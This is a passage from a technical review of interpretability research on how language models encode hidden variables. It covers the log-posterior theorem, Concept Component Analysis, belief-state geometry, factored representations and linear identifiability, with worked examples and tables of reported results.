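- **The concepts screen off the context.** Once the concepts are known, earlier words don't help predict the next one, so the concepts must include grammar.
- **The output vectors are diverse.** Some d + 1 tokens have output vectors whose differences from a reference are linearly independent, so the equations have a unique solution. Proofs about representations alone use the same condition.
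- **The text nearly reveals its concepts.** After the context and the next token, one configuration has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.
- **Single tokens barely shift the posterior.** The total variation distance between p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) is small compared with 1/|log ε|.
- **Swapping tokens barely matters in context.** Replacing y₀ with y changes log p(c|x, y₀) by at most δ for every configuration, and δ also approaches zero.

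The diversity condition is the easiest to check because it concerns only the network. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues searched the vocabularies of three Pythia models for suitable tokens and found enough independent directions to span nearly the whole representation space.

### Whether the conditions can hold together

The last condition causes trouble. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c|x, y) − log p(c|x, y₀) = log [p(y|c) / p(y₀|c)] − log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)].

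If the left side is within δ of zero for every configuration, the final log-ratio can vary by at most 2δ from one context to another. That log-ratio equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so if the output vectors are fixed and diverse, f(x) must approach the same vector for every context as δ approaches zero. The theorem then holds only because both sides are nearly constant.

The fourth condition has a similar side effect. It shrinks the error by making p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) small, but the same difference multiplies the log-posteriors in the informative term. The proof's estimates don't show that this term shrinks more slowly than the error. In *Concept Component Analysis*, which proves a related theorem, the lemma meant to remove the error instead shows that the informative term goes to zero.

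The football and cooking language shows the size of the error. With "goal" as the token and "salt" as the reference, the constants b cancel by symmetry, and the informative term is 0.82 times the log-odds of football. When the posterior for football is 0.99, this term is 3.76, while the correct log-ratio of the two words is 2.21. The error is therefore 1.55, up from 0.23 at a posterior of 0.9, so it grows as the text becomes more clearly about football. "Goal" and "salt" violate the fourth condition because each is strong evidence for its class.

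"Goal" and "team" come much closer to meeting that condition, with a total variation distance of only 0.02. As the posterior of football rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the informative term rises by 0.14 but the correct log-ratio rises by 0.02, so the formula predicts about six times the true change.

Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for ε = 0, where context and token together determine every concept with certainty. Their proof keeps only the configuration with probability one, whose logarithm is zero. But any other configuration that is possible given the token alone contributes the logarithm of zero to h, which is not finite, so the exact version requires each token to determine every concept by itself.

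Such tokens do yield the log-posterior, and without the other approximations. If a word occurs under only one configuration c, then p(y|x) = p(y|c) p(c|x), and so

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + constant.

This is an anchor word for a configuration. The model of Jiang and colleagues consists entirely of such words, which is why log-odds appeared in it so easily. An anchor word shifts the concept posterior as far as possible, which violates the fourth condition. The theorem's conclusion is therefore plausible for concepts with telltale words, such as the language of a text, but not for the reason the proof gives.

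### More configurations than dimensions

If the formula holds, recovering the log-posteriors from f(x) requires inverting A, which has d rows and one column per configuration. Representations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 4,096 entries, enough for the configurations of at most 12 binary concepts. Twenty-seven binary concepts have about 134 million configurations, so very different lists of log-posteriors can produce the same representation.

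An earlier version of the theorem avoided this by requiring a representation with as many dimensions as configurations. The revised version allows any number of dimensions, but its mixing matrix generally has no inverse. Even a perfect inversion would not isolate a concept directly, because the probability that a text is French is the sum of the probabilities of all configurations in which it is French, and the logarithm of that sum is not a linear function of the configurations' log-probabilities.

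*Concept Component Analysis* proposes a way out. If the context almost determines every concept, the joint posterior is close to the product of the posteriors of the separate concepts, and its logarithm is close to a sum:

log p(c|x) ≈ log p(c¹|x) + … + log p(c^m|x).

The representation is then a mixture of the log-posteriors of individual concepts. For 27 binary concepts, the mixing matrix needs 54 columns, which fits into 4,096 dimensions.

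The approximation is good for probabilities but can be poor for their logarithms. Suppose a text has a 99.9% chance of being in English and about London, and a 0.1% chance of being in French and about Paris. English and London each have a posterior of 99.9%, so the product gives French and Paris a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The two distributions are almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.008, but the natural logarithm for French and Paris is off by 6.9. Near-certainty therefore doesn't justify adding the concepts' log-probabilities for unlikely combinations, where the logarithms are largest in magnitude, but independence of the concepts given the context would justify it for all combinations.

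In a simulation with five binary concepts, Liu and colleagues trained a network with a ten-dimensional representation, far smaller than the 32 dimensions needed to list every configuration. Linear probes still classified the concepts with 92.3% accuracy. This supports the view that a network can represent concepts separately. It is weaker evidence that the representation encodes log-probabilities, because a classifier only has to find the more probable value.

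### Tests with pairs of words

The theorem implies that if two texts differ in a single binary concept, the difference between their representations should lie along that concept's direction. Researchers can check this without knowing any posterior. A linear probe for the concept should respond to its direction but only slightly to those of other concepts.

Liu and colleagues first ran simulations with random networks of binary concepts. They trained a model to predict one hidden item in an observation from the rest, then fitted linear classifiers to its representations. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the observations contained more items and so revealed more about the concepts. It stayed high for four to eight concepts and for both sparse and dense dependencies.

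For trained language models, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts that Park and others had assembled from a test of word analogies. Each concept has a list of word pairs, ranging from 4 pairs for "he" and "his" to 228 for German and Spanish translations. Most of the concepts concern word forms, such as "accept" and "accepts", or translation. For each concept, Liu and colleagues computed the average difference between the representations of paired words and trained a probe to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. They then scaled all the vectors to the same length and took the dot product of every average difference with every probe.

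In Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the resulting 27-by-27 table was close to the identity matrix, with high values where a probe was compared with its own concept and low values elsewhere. Using the same words to compute the differences and train the probes could have inflated the match, but the pattern held when a separate half of the pairs was used for each step. Probes trained on randomly permuted labels did not reproduce it. Eight further concepts, including good against bad and authentic against fake, gave similar results in Pythia models.

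This is good evidence that these concepts have distinct directions that carry over to new words. But the concept is often plain from the word itself, as with "accepts", so the test involves little inference of anything hidden. The result also isn't evidence for log-probabilities over probabilities. If the representation were linear in the probabilities, paired words would still differ along one direction per concept, and the table would look the same.

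Liu and colleagues also tried to check whether real models meet the third and fourth conditions. They normalized the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to one and treated them as a rough posterior. The total variation distances were at most 0.29, and their products with |log ε| were below 0.09, which they took as support. But they estimated ε at 0.75, while the theorem requires a value near zero. The products are small because |log ε| is small when ε is close to one. The normalized outputs are also hard to interpret as a posterior, since a word can be both plural and French.

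*Concept Component Analysis* offers a better check by measuring a probe's uncertainty about each concept separately. In the two larger Pythia models, this uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty of a binary posterior of 98%. However, the theorem requires near-certainty about all concepts jointly. If 27 independent concepts each had 0.15 bits of uncertainty, the total would be about 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely configurations.

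### Sparse autoencoders as a test

The theorem suggests a standard for judging sparse autoencoders. If f(x) is a mixture of log-posteriors, an autoencoder that has found the true concepts should have one feature per concept, which tracks that concept's log-posterior. Liu and colleagues used probes to estimate the posteriors of the 27 concepts, then matched each concept to the autoencoder feature that correlated with it best, using each feature at most once.

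They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 32,768 features, on the last layer of three Pythia models. One, a new design, adds a penalty meant to capture dependencies between concepts. It had the highest average correlation, 0.77 on the largest model, against 0.70 to 0.76 for the others. All the averages were below 0.8, but the correlations for individual concepts varied widely. "He" and "his", with only four pairs, reached 0.995, while "small" and "big" had a correlation as low as 0.35 in one autoencoder.

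Liu and colleagues correlate the exponential of a feature with the probe's raw output, which in logistic regression is a log-odds. They treat a correlation of 1 as perfect recovery, but even a feature that was exactly a log-posterior would generally score below 1, because its exponential would be a probability, which isn't a linear function of log-odds. The scores can rank methods roughly, but the gap between 0.77 and 1 doesn't measure how much the autoencoders miss.

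### Concept Component Analysis

Concept Component Analysis, or ConCA, tries to undo the mixture without labels. Liu and colleagues use a linear encoder followed by a normalisation step, and then a linear decoder:

z = normalise(W₁ f(x) + b₁), and f̂(x) = W₂ z + b₂.

Each entry of z should be the log-posterior of one value of one concept. An ordinary sparse autoencoder usually sets negative entries to zero. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this step would set every entry to zero, and ConCA leaves it out.

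The reconstruction alone can't determine z. One can multiply z by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the decoder, and the output stays the same. ConCA therefore assumes that only a few concepts are present in any text, and training minimises

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α · (a sparsity penalty on the exponential of z).

The exponential matters because a log-probability of zero means certainty. A penalty that pushed the entries of z toward zero would therefore push every concept's probability toward 1. An absent concept has a large negative entry, such as −4.6 for a probability of 1%, which gets close to zero only after exponentiation. Since exponentials can explode during training, Liu and colleagues replace them with smoother functions, mainly SoftPlus, log(1 + e^z), which almost equals e^z when z is very negative and grows only linearly when z is large and positive.

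They compared ConCA with sparse autoencoders on the same 27 concepts. The top-k autoencoder keeps 32 features per input, while p-annealing uses a sparsity penalty that becomes stricter during training. The average correlations were:

| Model | Top-k autoencoder | p-annealing autoencoder | ConCA with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
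| Pythia 2.8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

ConCA had the highest correlation on every model, though it reconstructed the representations of Gemma and Qwen less accurately than p-annealing did. It also had higher correlations than the autoencoders on 23 further concepts, including politeness and sentiment.

It is less clear whether the features are also more useful. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks with between 4 and 128 labelled examples each. Classifiers using ConCA features often did better than those using autoencoder features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance through translation or inserted letters, ConCA did better in nearly all settings. The researchers also replaced 10,000 hidden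 states of the smallest Pythia model with reconstructions, and ConCA's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions best.

The gains may have little to do with logarithms. On the smallest model, changing the strength of the sparsity penalty hardly affected the correlations. The type of normalisation mattered much more. With batch normalisation, ConCA scored 0.65, the same as p-annealing. When Liu and colleagues limited the model's activations so they could use the true exponential, the correlation was about 0.70, below the 0.73 for SoftPlus.

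The method also doesn't force the entries of z to be log-probabilities. They can be positive, and the exponentials of the entries for one concept's values needn't add up to one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the recovered concepts to be unique, since it is unknown whether the mixing matrix meets the conditions under which sparsity guarantees uniqueness.

### Probabilities or logarithms

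A representation could instead be linear in the posterior probabilities themselves. This is hard to distinguish from encoding log-probabilities while a text is ambiguous, but the two diverge as the text becomes clear. Suppose the posterior probability that a text is French rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. These values are close together, but their log-odds are 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91. If the representation encodes logarithms, the two increases change it by about the same amount. If it encodes probabilities, the second change is a tenth of the first.

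Logarithms make it easy to add up evidence word by word, but predicting the next word rarely requires the precision of log-probabilities. A model that is 99% sure of a subject predicts the next word almost as well as one that is 99.9% sure.

For the last layer, the softmax form settles part of the question. In the four-word language, "goal" is ten times as likely under football as under cooking, and "salt" the reverse. The following table gives the log-ratio of "goal" to "salt" that a correct model must produce, and what it would be if the words were 10,000 times as likely under their own class:

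| Posterior of football | Log-odds of football | Log-ratio, words 10 times as likely | Log-ratio, words 10,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.21 | 4.59 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.29 | 6.81 |

The log-ratio levels off at log 10, or 2.30, with ordinary topic words and behaves much like a probability. With words that almost never appear under the wrong class, it follows the log-odds closely. The last layer should therefore encode a text's language, which has many such words, roughly as log-odds, and its broad subject roughly as a probability. Neither the log-posterior theorem nor a theory based on probabilities would be right for all concepts.

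Recent experiments with known posteriors come close to testing this. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text that contains an artificial hidden variable with eight states. A linear regression from the model's internal vectors to the correct posterior probabilities explained 49% of their variation at the best layer. The regression's top guess was right 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer. The unexplained half of the variation might mean that the model lacks some of the information, or that it encodes log-probabilities, which a linear fit to probabilities captures badly.

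*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) instead reads a model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences with probes that output a whole distribution, trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct one. Probes of this kind usually end in a softmax, which makes them linear in log-probabilities. The probes recovered the beliefs from the middle layers onward in fine-tuned models. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't use their scores to tell which encoding fits better.

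*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) directly tests whether models add evidence correctly. Two agreeing signs of a hidden cause should give twice the log-odds of one. In a context held out of training, the log-odds were correct after one sign but less than double after two. The hidden cause is a token that the model predicts, so the softmax makes the cause's log-odds linear in the last layer by construction. The shortfall shows an error in the model's inference, but not how the model would encode a cause it never has to predict.

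An experiment could test whether a representation is linear in log-odds or in probabilities by planting a binary concept with a known posterior and collecting contexts of equal length at posteriors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The average change in the representation from 0.5 to 0.9 defines a direction and a unit of length. If the representation is linear in log-odds, the contexts at 0.99 and 0.999 should lie 2.09 and 3.14 units from the 0.5 contexts along this direction. If it is linear in probabilities, they should lie at 1.23 and 1.25 units. Classification accuracy can't distinguish the two encodings, because both put the contexts in the same order.

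The test should use a concept with no telltale words and include the middle layers in the measurement. When words are only ten times as likely under one value of the concept as under the other, correct predictions put the last layer at 1.41 and 1.46 units in the directions that affect the next word, regardless of what the earlier layers do. Evenly spaced contexts in the middle layers would mean that the network tracks log-odds more precisely than its next prediction requires.

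## Hidden states that split into separate factors

A conversation can change speaker without changing subject, and a match report can move from the first half to the second. Describing such properties requires a hidden state that changes as the text proceeds, as in a hidden Markov model. To predict the text well, a model has to keep updating its belief, the term in this literature for its posterior over the current state. One research group argues that transformers represent these beliefs in their internal vectors and keep a separate belief for each part of the hidden state when it has several.

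### How a token updates the belief

Let the row vector η list the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. For every token x there is a matrix T_x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and producing x. Reading x changes the belief to

η′ = ηT_x / (the sum of the entries of ηT_x).

Suppose that the subject in the football and cooking language stays the same from word to word with probability 0.9. The matrix for "salt" is then:

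| From | To football | To cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Cooking | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

After "goal", the belief is 0.909 for football and 0.091 for cooking. Multiplying by the matrix gives 0.041 and 0.086, which add up to 0.128, the probability that "salt" comes next. Dividing by this total gives the 68% probability of cooking mentioned earlier for "goal salt".

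In a generalized hidden Markov model, the entries of η need not be probabilities, but the update has the same form. Shai and colleagues call η the predictive vector because it contains all the information the past gives about the future. Two contexts with the same predictive vector have the same probabilities for every continuation, not only for the next token. When texts mix topics, "goal salt" and the same two words repeated ten times have the same probabilities for the next word but not for longer continuations, so their predictive vectors differ. The documents in the theory of prompting are a special case in which one part of the state, the document's class, never changes. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* extends the theory of belief geometry to that case.

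### Belief geometry in small transformers

The experimental work began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers on artificial processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, so they could calculate the exact belief after every input. One process, called Mess3, has three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs plotted together form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's 64-entry internal vectors to the exact beliefs closely reproduced this fractal.

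The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held for the 80% of inputs left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. So the fractal wasn't an artefact of projecting many dimensions onto two.

In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, just as the probability of "goal" determined the probability of football, so any accurate predictor has the belief in some form. A second process, which produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, is more informative because many of its 36 possible beliefs have the same next-token probabilities. Regression on any single layer failed to recover the full set of beliefs, but regression on all the layers together succeeded. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances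 between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

The linear form of these representations is an empirical finding, since accurate prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They didn't test how their own networks update a belief. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) traces the update to attention, which carries out a partial version of Bayesian inference in parallel. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* adds evidence that networks use such beliefs. In models with 4,051 parameters, interventions on the internal belief changed the predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

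The match with exact beliefs may have a limit. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps, and the error of the linear readout fell roughly as a power law. In one run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't express the exact posterior, so it may settle on a slightly different representation.

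The number of hidden states is a bigger obstacle to applying the theory to language. Shai and colleagues expected a network with minimal loss to need as many dimensions as the process has hidden states. For natural language, that would be far more dimensions than any model's internal vectors have, so they concluded that the beliefs would have to be compressed.

### Joint and factored beliefs

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes a form this compression could take. In its simplest example, each of two factors has two hidden states and emits a 0 or a 1 at every step. The text shows only a letter for each pair of digits: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

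A joint representation gives the probability of every combination of hidden states. Two factors with two states each have four combinations, and because their probabilities add up to one, the joint representation varies in three dimensions. A factored representation stores a separate belief for each factor, which takes two dimensions. Suppose the first factor is in its first state with probability 0.9, the second is in its first state with probability 0.6, and the two are independent. Multiplying the separate beliefs then recovers all four joint probabilities, which are 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04.

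This works for a whole text only if reading a token never makes the beliefs dependent. Shai and colleagues call the factors conditionally independent if every token's matrix is a tensor product,

T_x = T_x,1 ⊗ T_x,2 ⊗ … ⊗ T_x,N,

where T_x,n is the matrix for factor n. The tensor product multiplies each entry of one matrix by each entry of the other, so the probability of a joint move is a product with one term per factor. For two factors, this gives

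(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T_x,1 ⊗ T_x,2) = (η₁T_x,1) ⊗ (η₂T_x,2).

The sum used to normalise the result splits in the same way, so if the beliefs start out independent, the belief about each factor can update without reference to the others, and the factored representation loses no information. The factors can still influence one another through their outputs, which the token reveals. For example, one factor's output may control how the next factor moves.

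Some words would break the condition. Suppose a text is in English or French and about football or baking, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that "baguette" is equally probable in three of them and never appears in English football reports. After "baguette", each of the three has a probability of one third. Considered separately, French and baking each have a probability of two thirds. Multiplying the separate beliefs as if they were independent gives English football a probability of one ninth, although that combination is impossible. The loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint belief and this product, is about 0.25 bits.

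The factored form saves far more when there are more factors. If factor n has a state with d_n dimensions, the two representations vary in

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions,
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

Five factors with three-dimensional states need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions when represented jointly and 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 when factored. Ten such factors need 59,048 dimensions jointly and 20 when factored. Each "− 1" reflects normalisation.

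Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis is that transformers are biased towards representing separate beliefs in mutually perpendicular subspaces, even when a joint representation would predict better. Under this hypothesis, a factor can occupy several dimensions, unlike in the theory that each binary concept has a single direction.

### Five factors behind one stream of tokens

To test this, they combined five generators. Three were Mess3 processes, which stay in their current state with probability 0.7 and emit the matching symbol with probability 0.6. The other two were Bloch Walk processes, which emit four symbols and which no finite hidden Markov model can generate. A Bloch Walk's state follows the mathematics of a single quantum bit and is a point in a disc, so it varies in two dimensions, as does a belief about a Mess3 process's hidden state.

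At each step, the five symbols together determined one token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The network received only arbitrary token numbers, so it had to learn from their statistics which tokens shared a symbol.

The main transformer had four layers and internal vectors with 120 entries, and the researchers trained it on sequences of eight tokens. Because 120 entries can't hold all 242 joint dimensions, they also trained networks whose vectors had up to 480 entries. They also tried sequences of 33 and 101 tokens. These variations gave similar results.

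Linear regression recovered all five beliefs accurately from the last layer. That alone doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, since one can compute the separate beliefs from a joint representation too. The number of dimensions does distinguish them. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the network's vectors. After training, it took 11, while the joint representation would have needed 135. (This is fewer than 242 because some joint dimensions vary very little.)

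To find each factor's directions, Shai and colleagues varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. They subtracted the average vector for each fixed setting, which left only the variation due to the chosen factor. After training, the dimensions needed for each of the five factors added up to 14, and the combined data needed 12. Before training, the separate total was far larger than the combined one, so the factors shared most of their directions.

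Matching totals don't prove that the subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. The researchers therefore measured the overlap between pairs of subspaces directly. The overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs, but only in each factor's two main directions. Those two directions were enough to reproduce most of the factor's belief geometry. The evidence supports the claim that the subspaces are approximately perpendicular.

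The structure was already present in the token embeddings. After training, the embedding table had about 12 substantial dimensions, and different pairs of them sorted the tokens by the symbols of different factors. Describing each factor's symbols separately takes 12 dimensions, with two for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor.

A further experiment arranged the factors in a chain, so that each factor's symbol determined which version of the next factor's process ran. The factors were no longer independent, but they still met the tensor-product condition. The trained network again needed about 10 dimensions.

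The softmax makes the result for the last layer less surprising. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The log-ratios between tokens can therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, and the softmax form makes them linear in the representation. Any further dimensions of a joint belief would be useless for predicting the next token. So a figure near 11 is about what accurate prediction requires at this layer, even without a bias towards factoring. The embeddings are better evidence of such a bias, because the softmax doesn't constrain the input vectors in this way.

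### When factoring loses information

The noise experiments test the bias itself, because separate beliefs about the factors are not enough for the best prediction there. The researchers replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, and the input didn't show which tokens were genuine. A genuine token should change the beliefs about all five factors and a random one should change none, so the correct beliefs become correlated.

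Suppose two factors each have two equally likely states, and a genuine token would raise the probability of each factor's first state to 0.9. If the token has an even chance of being noise, the probability that both factors are in their first state is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Each factor separately has a 0.7 probability of being in its first state, and the product of these probabilities is only 0.49.

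Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels, from zero to 50%. At every level, the representation shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, it later expanded and the networks' predictions improved. Even at the highest noise levels, the final distribution of variance over dimensions looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

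They interpret this as a bias towards factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. A more general explanation is that networks learn the largest effects first. When the beliefs are only moderately confident, most of the change in a noisy token's probability comes from the separate effects of the factors, and interactions between factors add smaller corrections. A network that learns the separate effects before the interactions would pass through a factored stage even without a specific bias towards factoring. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

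Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward, also separate the factors, though less sharply than transformers do. A plain recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, while one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs showed this wider spread with only 32 units. A plain network with 256 units had room for the joint representation, but its variance was still distributed more like the factored prediction. Linear regression recovered all five factors in every case.

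*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports less separation in a transformer. Levinson also combined three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes, with different parameters, and trained a three-layer network on the resulting 432-token vocabulary. The directions that best displayed one factor also separated the symbols of at least one other, and Levinson concludes that the factors share directions. But those directions came from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance and can mix perpendicular factors when their variances are similar. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about orthogonality but doesn't refute it. Levinson still matched a separate group of sparse autoencoder features to each factor without using labels. These groups explained 31% to 89% of the variation in the true beliefs.

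The synthetic tokens also make the task easier than natural language would. Every token specifies the output of all five factors, so the network receives evidence about each of them at every step. This design can't extend to many factors, because each added factor multiplies the vocabulary size. Each factor's next-symbol probabilities also determine its belief, so these experiments don't test whether a network keeps information that is useful only for later predictions.

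They also can't show whether representations encode probabilities or their logarithms, because the two differ clearly only near certainty, and with these settings the belief in any Mess3 state never exceeds about 82%.

### Tests closer to natural text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* describes a more realistic test with one hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary text while the experimenter nudged its internal vectors along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its neighbours. A second model, with 110 million parameters, was then trained on the text.

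A control model was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states. On the ring-structured text, regression on the control model's vectors explained 41% of the variation in the correct belief, compared with 49% for the model trained on that text. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the allowed moves doesn't help. Together, these results suggest that the model trained on ring-structured text had learned how the variable moves as well as what each state looks like. The study leaves texts with several planted variables to future work.

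Levinson also searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. Levinson grouped 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would. Thirteen groups qualified. In five of them, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three random comparison groups passed according to the reported figures, but one did according to a caption.

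Steering the model changed its output as expected for only one of the five groups. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Since nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary text, the search can't confirm that these shapes are beliefs.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) reports the most direct test of separate factors in pretrained models. Zhang and Marin-Llobet built documents from handwritten English and German sentences, with a house and a field as the topics. The language switched every three sentences and the topic every four. They studied two variables, which they call timers: the number of sentences since the last language switch and the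 number since the last topic switch.

They tested ten models with one to seven billion parameters. For each timer, they found the plane containing the average internal vectors for its three values. They then removed that plane from the vectors and trained a new linear decoder on what was left. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, and the averages over the ten models were:

| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
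|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

So removing one timer's plane hardly affected the other timer. The timers' effects on the vectors were also roughly additive. Interactions accounted for 10.1% of the variance among the nine combinations of timer values, compared with 5.2% in simulated data with no true interaction and about 50% with shuffled labels.

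However, the planes weren't perpendicular. The smaller angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, while unrelated planes in the same space were 79.7 degrees apart. Each plane also contained some information about the other timer. Selectivity weakened when the timers had more values. With 51 values, removing the other timer's plane did 5.7% as much damage as removing the timer's own plane, up from 0.2% with three values.

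These results support separate but overlapping representations in models trained on natural text. They don't test whether the models represent uncertainty, because the text shows when the language or topic last changed. They also don't show that the models use the planes. Moving a vector to another timer value's position in the plane changed the decoded value 94.2% of the time. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved the language timer from one to two, the model's preference between English and German continuations showed no consistent effect specific to that timer. The models' predictions depended on the position in the schedule, so the models must have tracked it somehow. Later layers may have recomputed the position from the earlier sentences, which the intervention left unchanged.

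Interventions have worked better for single variables. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The internal vectors for the seven answers lay in order around a loop, and so did the model's output probabilities. Moving a vector along the loop shifted the answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent. The shape of the representation affects what the model does, at least when a task involves one variable at a time.

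## The view that prediction singles out no hidden variables

Under each theory so far, a good predictor encodes specific hidden variables. The opposing view is that the directions researchers label "French" or "football" are one way among many to describe what a model represents, and that nothing in the prediction task favours them.

### Different vectors, same predictions

Suppose a context has the representation f = (1, 2) and a token has the output vector g = (2, 3). The token's score is their dot product, 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. If we add the second entry of f to its first and subtract the first entry of g from its second, f becomes (3, 2) and g becomes (2, 1). The score is still 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

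Both changes come from one invertible matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new representation is Af and the new output vector is (A⁻¹)ᵀg. Any other invertible matrix would also work, because

(Af)·((A⁻¹)ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g = f·g.

Changing every representation and output vector in this way leaves the scores, probabilities and training loss unchanged.

But the entries no longer mean the same thing. Suppose the first entry of f measured evidence that a text is French and the second measured evidence that it is in the past tense. After the change, the first entry measures the sum of the two. A linear probe can still recover the evidence for French by subtracting the second entry from the first (3 − 2 = 1), but a probe of the original model could recover the sum just as easily. There is therefore no basis in the predictions for calling French a concept and the sum a mixture.

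Angles change too. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Correct prediction therefore can't explain why Shai and colleagues found factors in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Something about the network or its training must favour that arrangement.

### Linear identifiability

Roeder and colleagues proved that two models that both predict correctly can differ in the last layer only by these linear maps, provided that both meet the diversity condition used in the log-posterior theorem. If f(x) has d entries, there must be d tokens whose output vectors, after subtracting that of a reference token y₀, are linearly independent. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its f(x) has at most 1,600 entries. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised output vectors almost never fail the condition.

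For the proof, suppose two models f, g and f′, g′ give the same probabilities in every context. Equal probabilities imply equal log-ratios, so for each of the d tokens yᵢ

f′(x)·(g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)).

Let L be the matrix whose columns are the d differences in the first model, and L′ the same matrix for the second. The d equations then become

L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

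The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible. They depend on the chosen tokens but not on the context, so a single invertible matrix converts every representation in one model into its counterpart in the other. A similar argument applies to the output vectors if the representations also span the whole space.

This proof involves no hidden variables, so it would apply equally to a model of English, chess records or random strings. But it rules out the extreme view that a representation is arbitrary, because any quantity that is linear in the last layer of one perfect model is also linear in the last layer of every other.

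Real models are imperfect, and linear maps don't align their vectors exactly, but Roeder and colleagues found the expected tendency. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align the models' vectors. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they tested. In experiments with images, the alignment improved with more data and larger networks.

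### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Linear structure is so common in language models that it seems to call for an explanation in terms of concepts. Marconato and colleagues offer a way to describe it without any. For example, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". They show that this is equivalent to a regularity in the predictions: for some number β and every context x,

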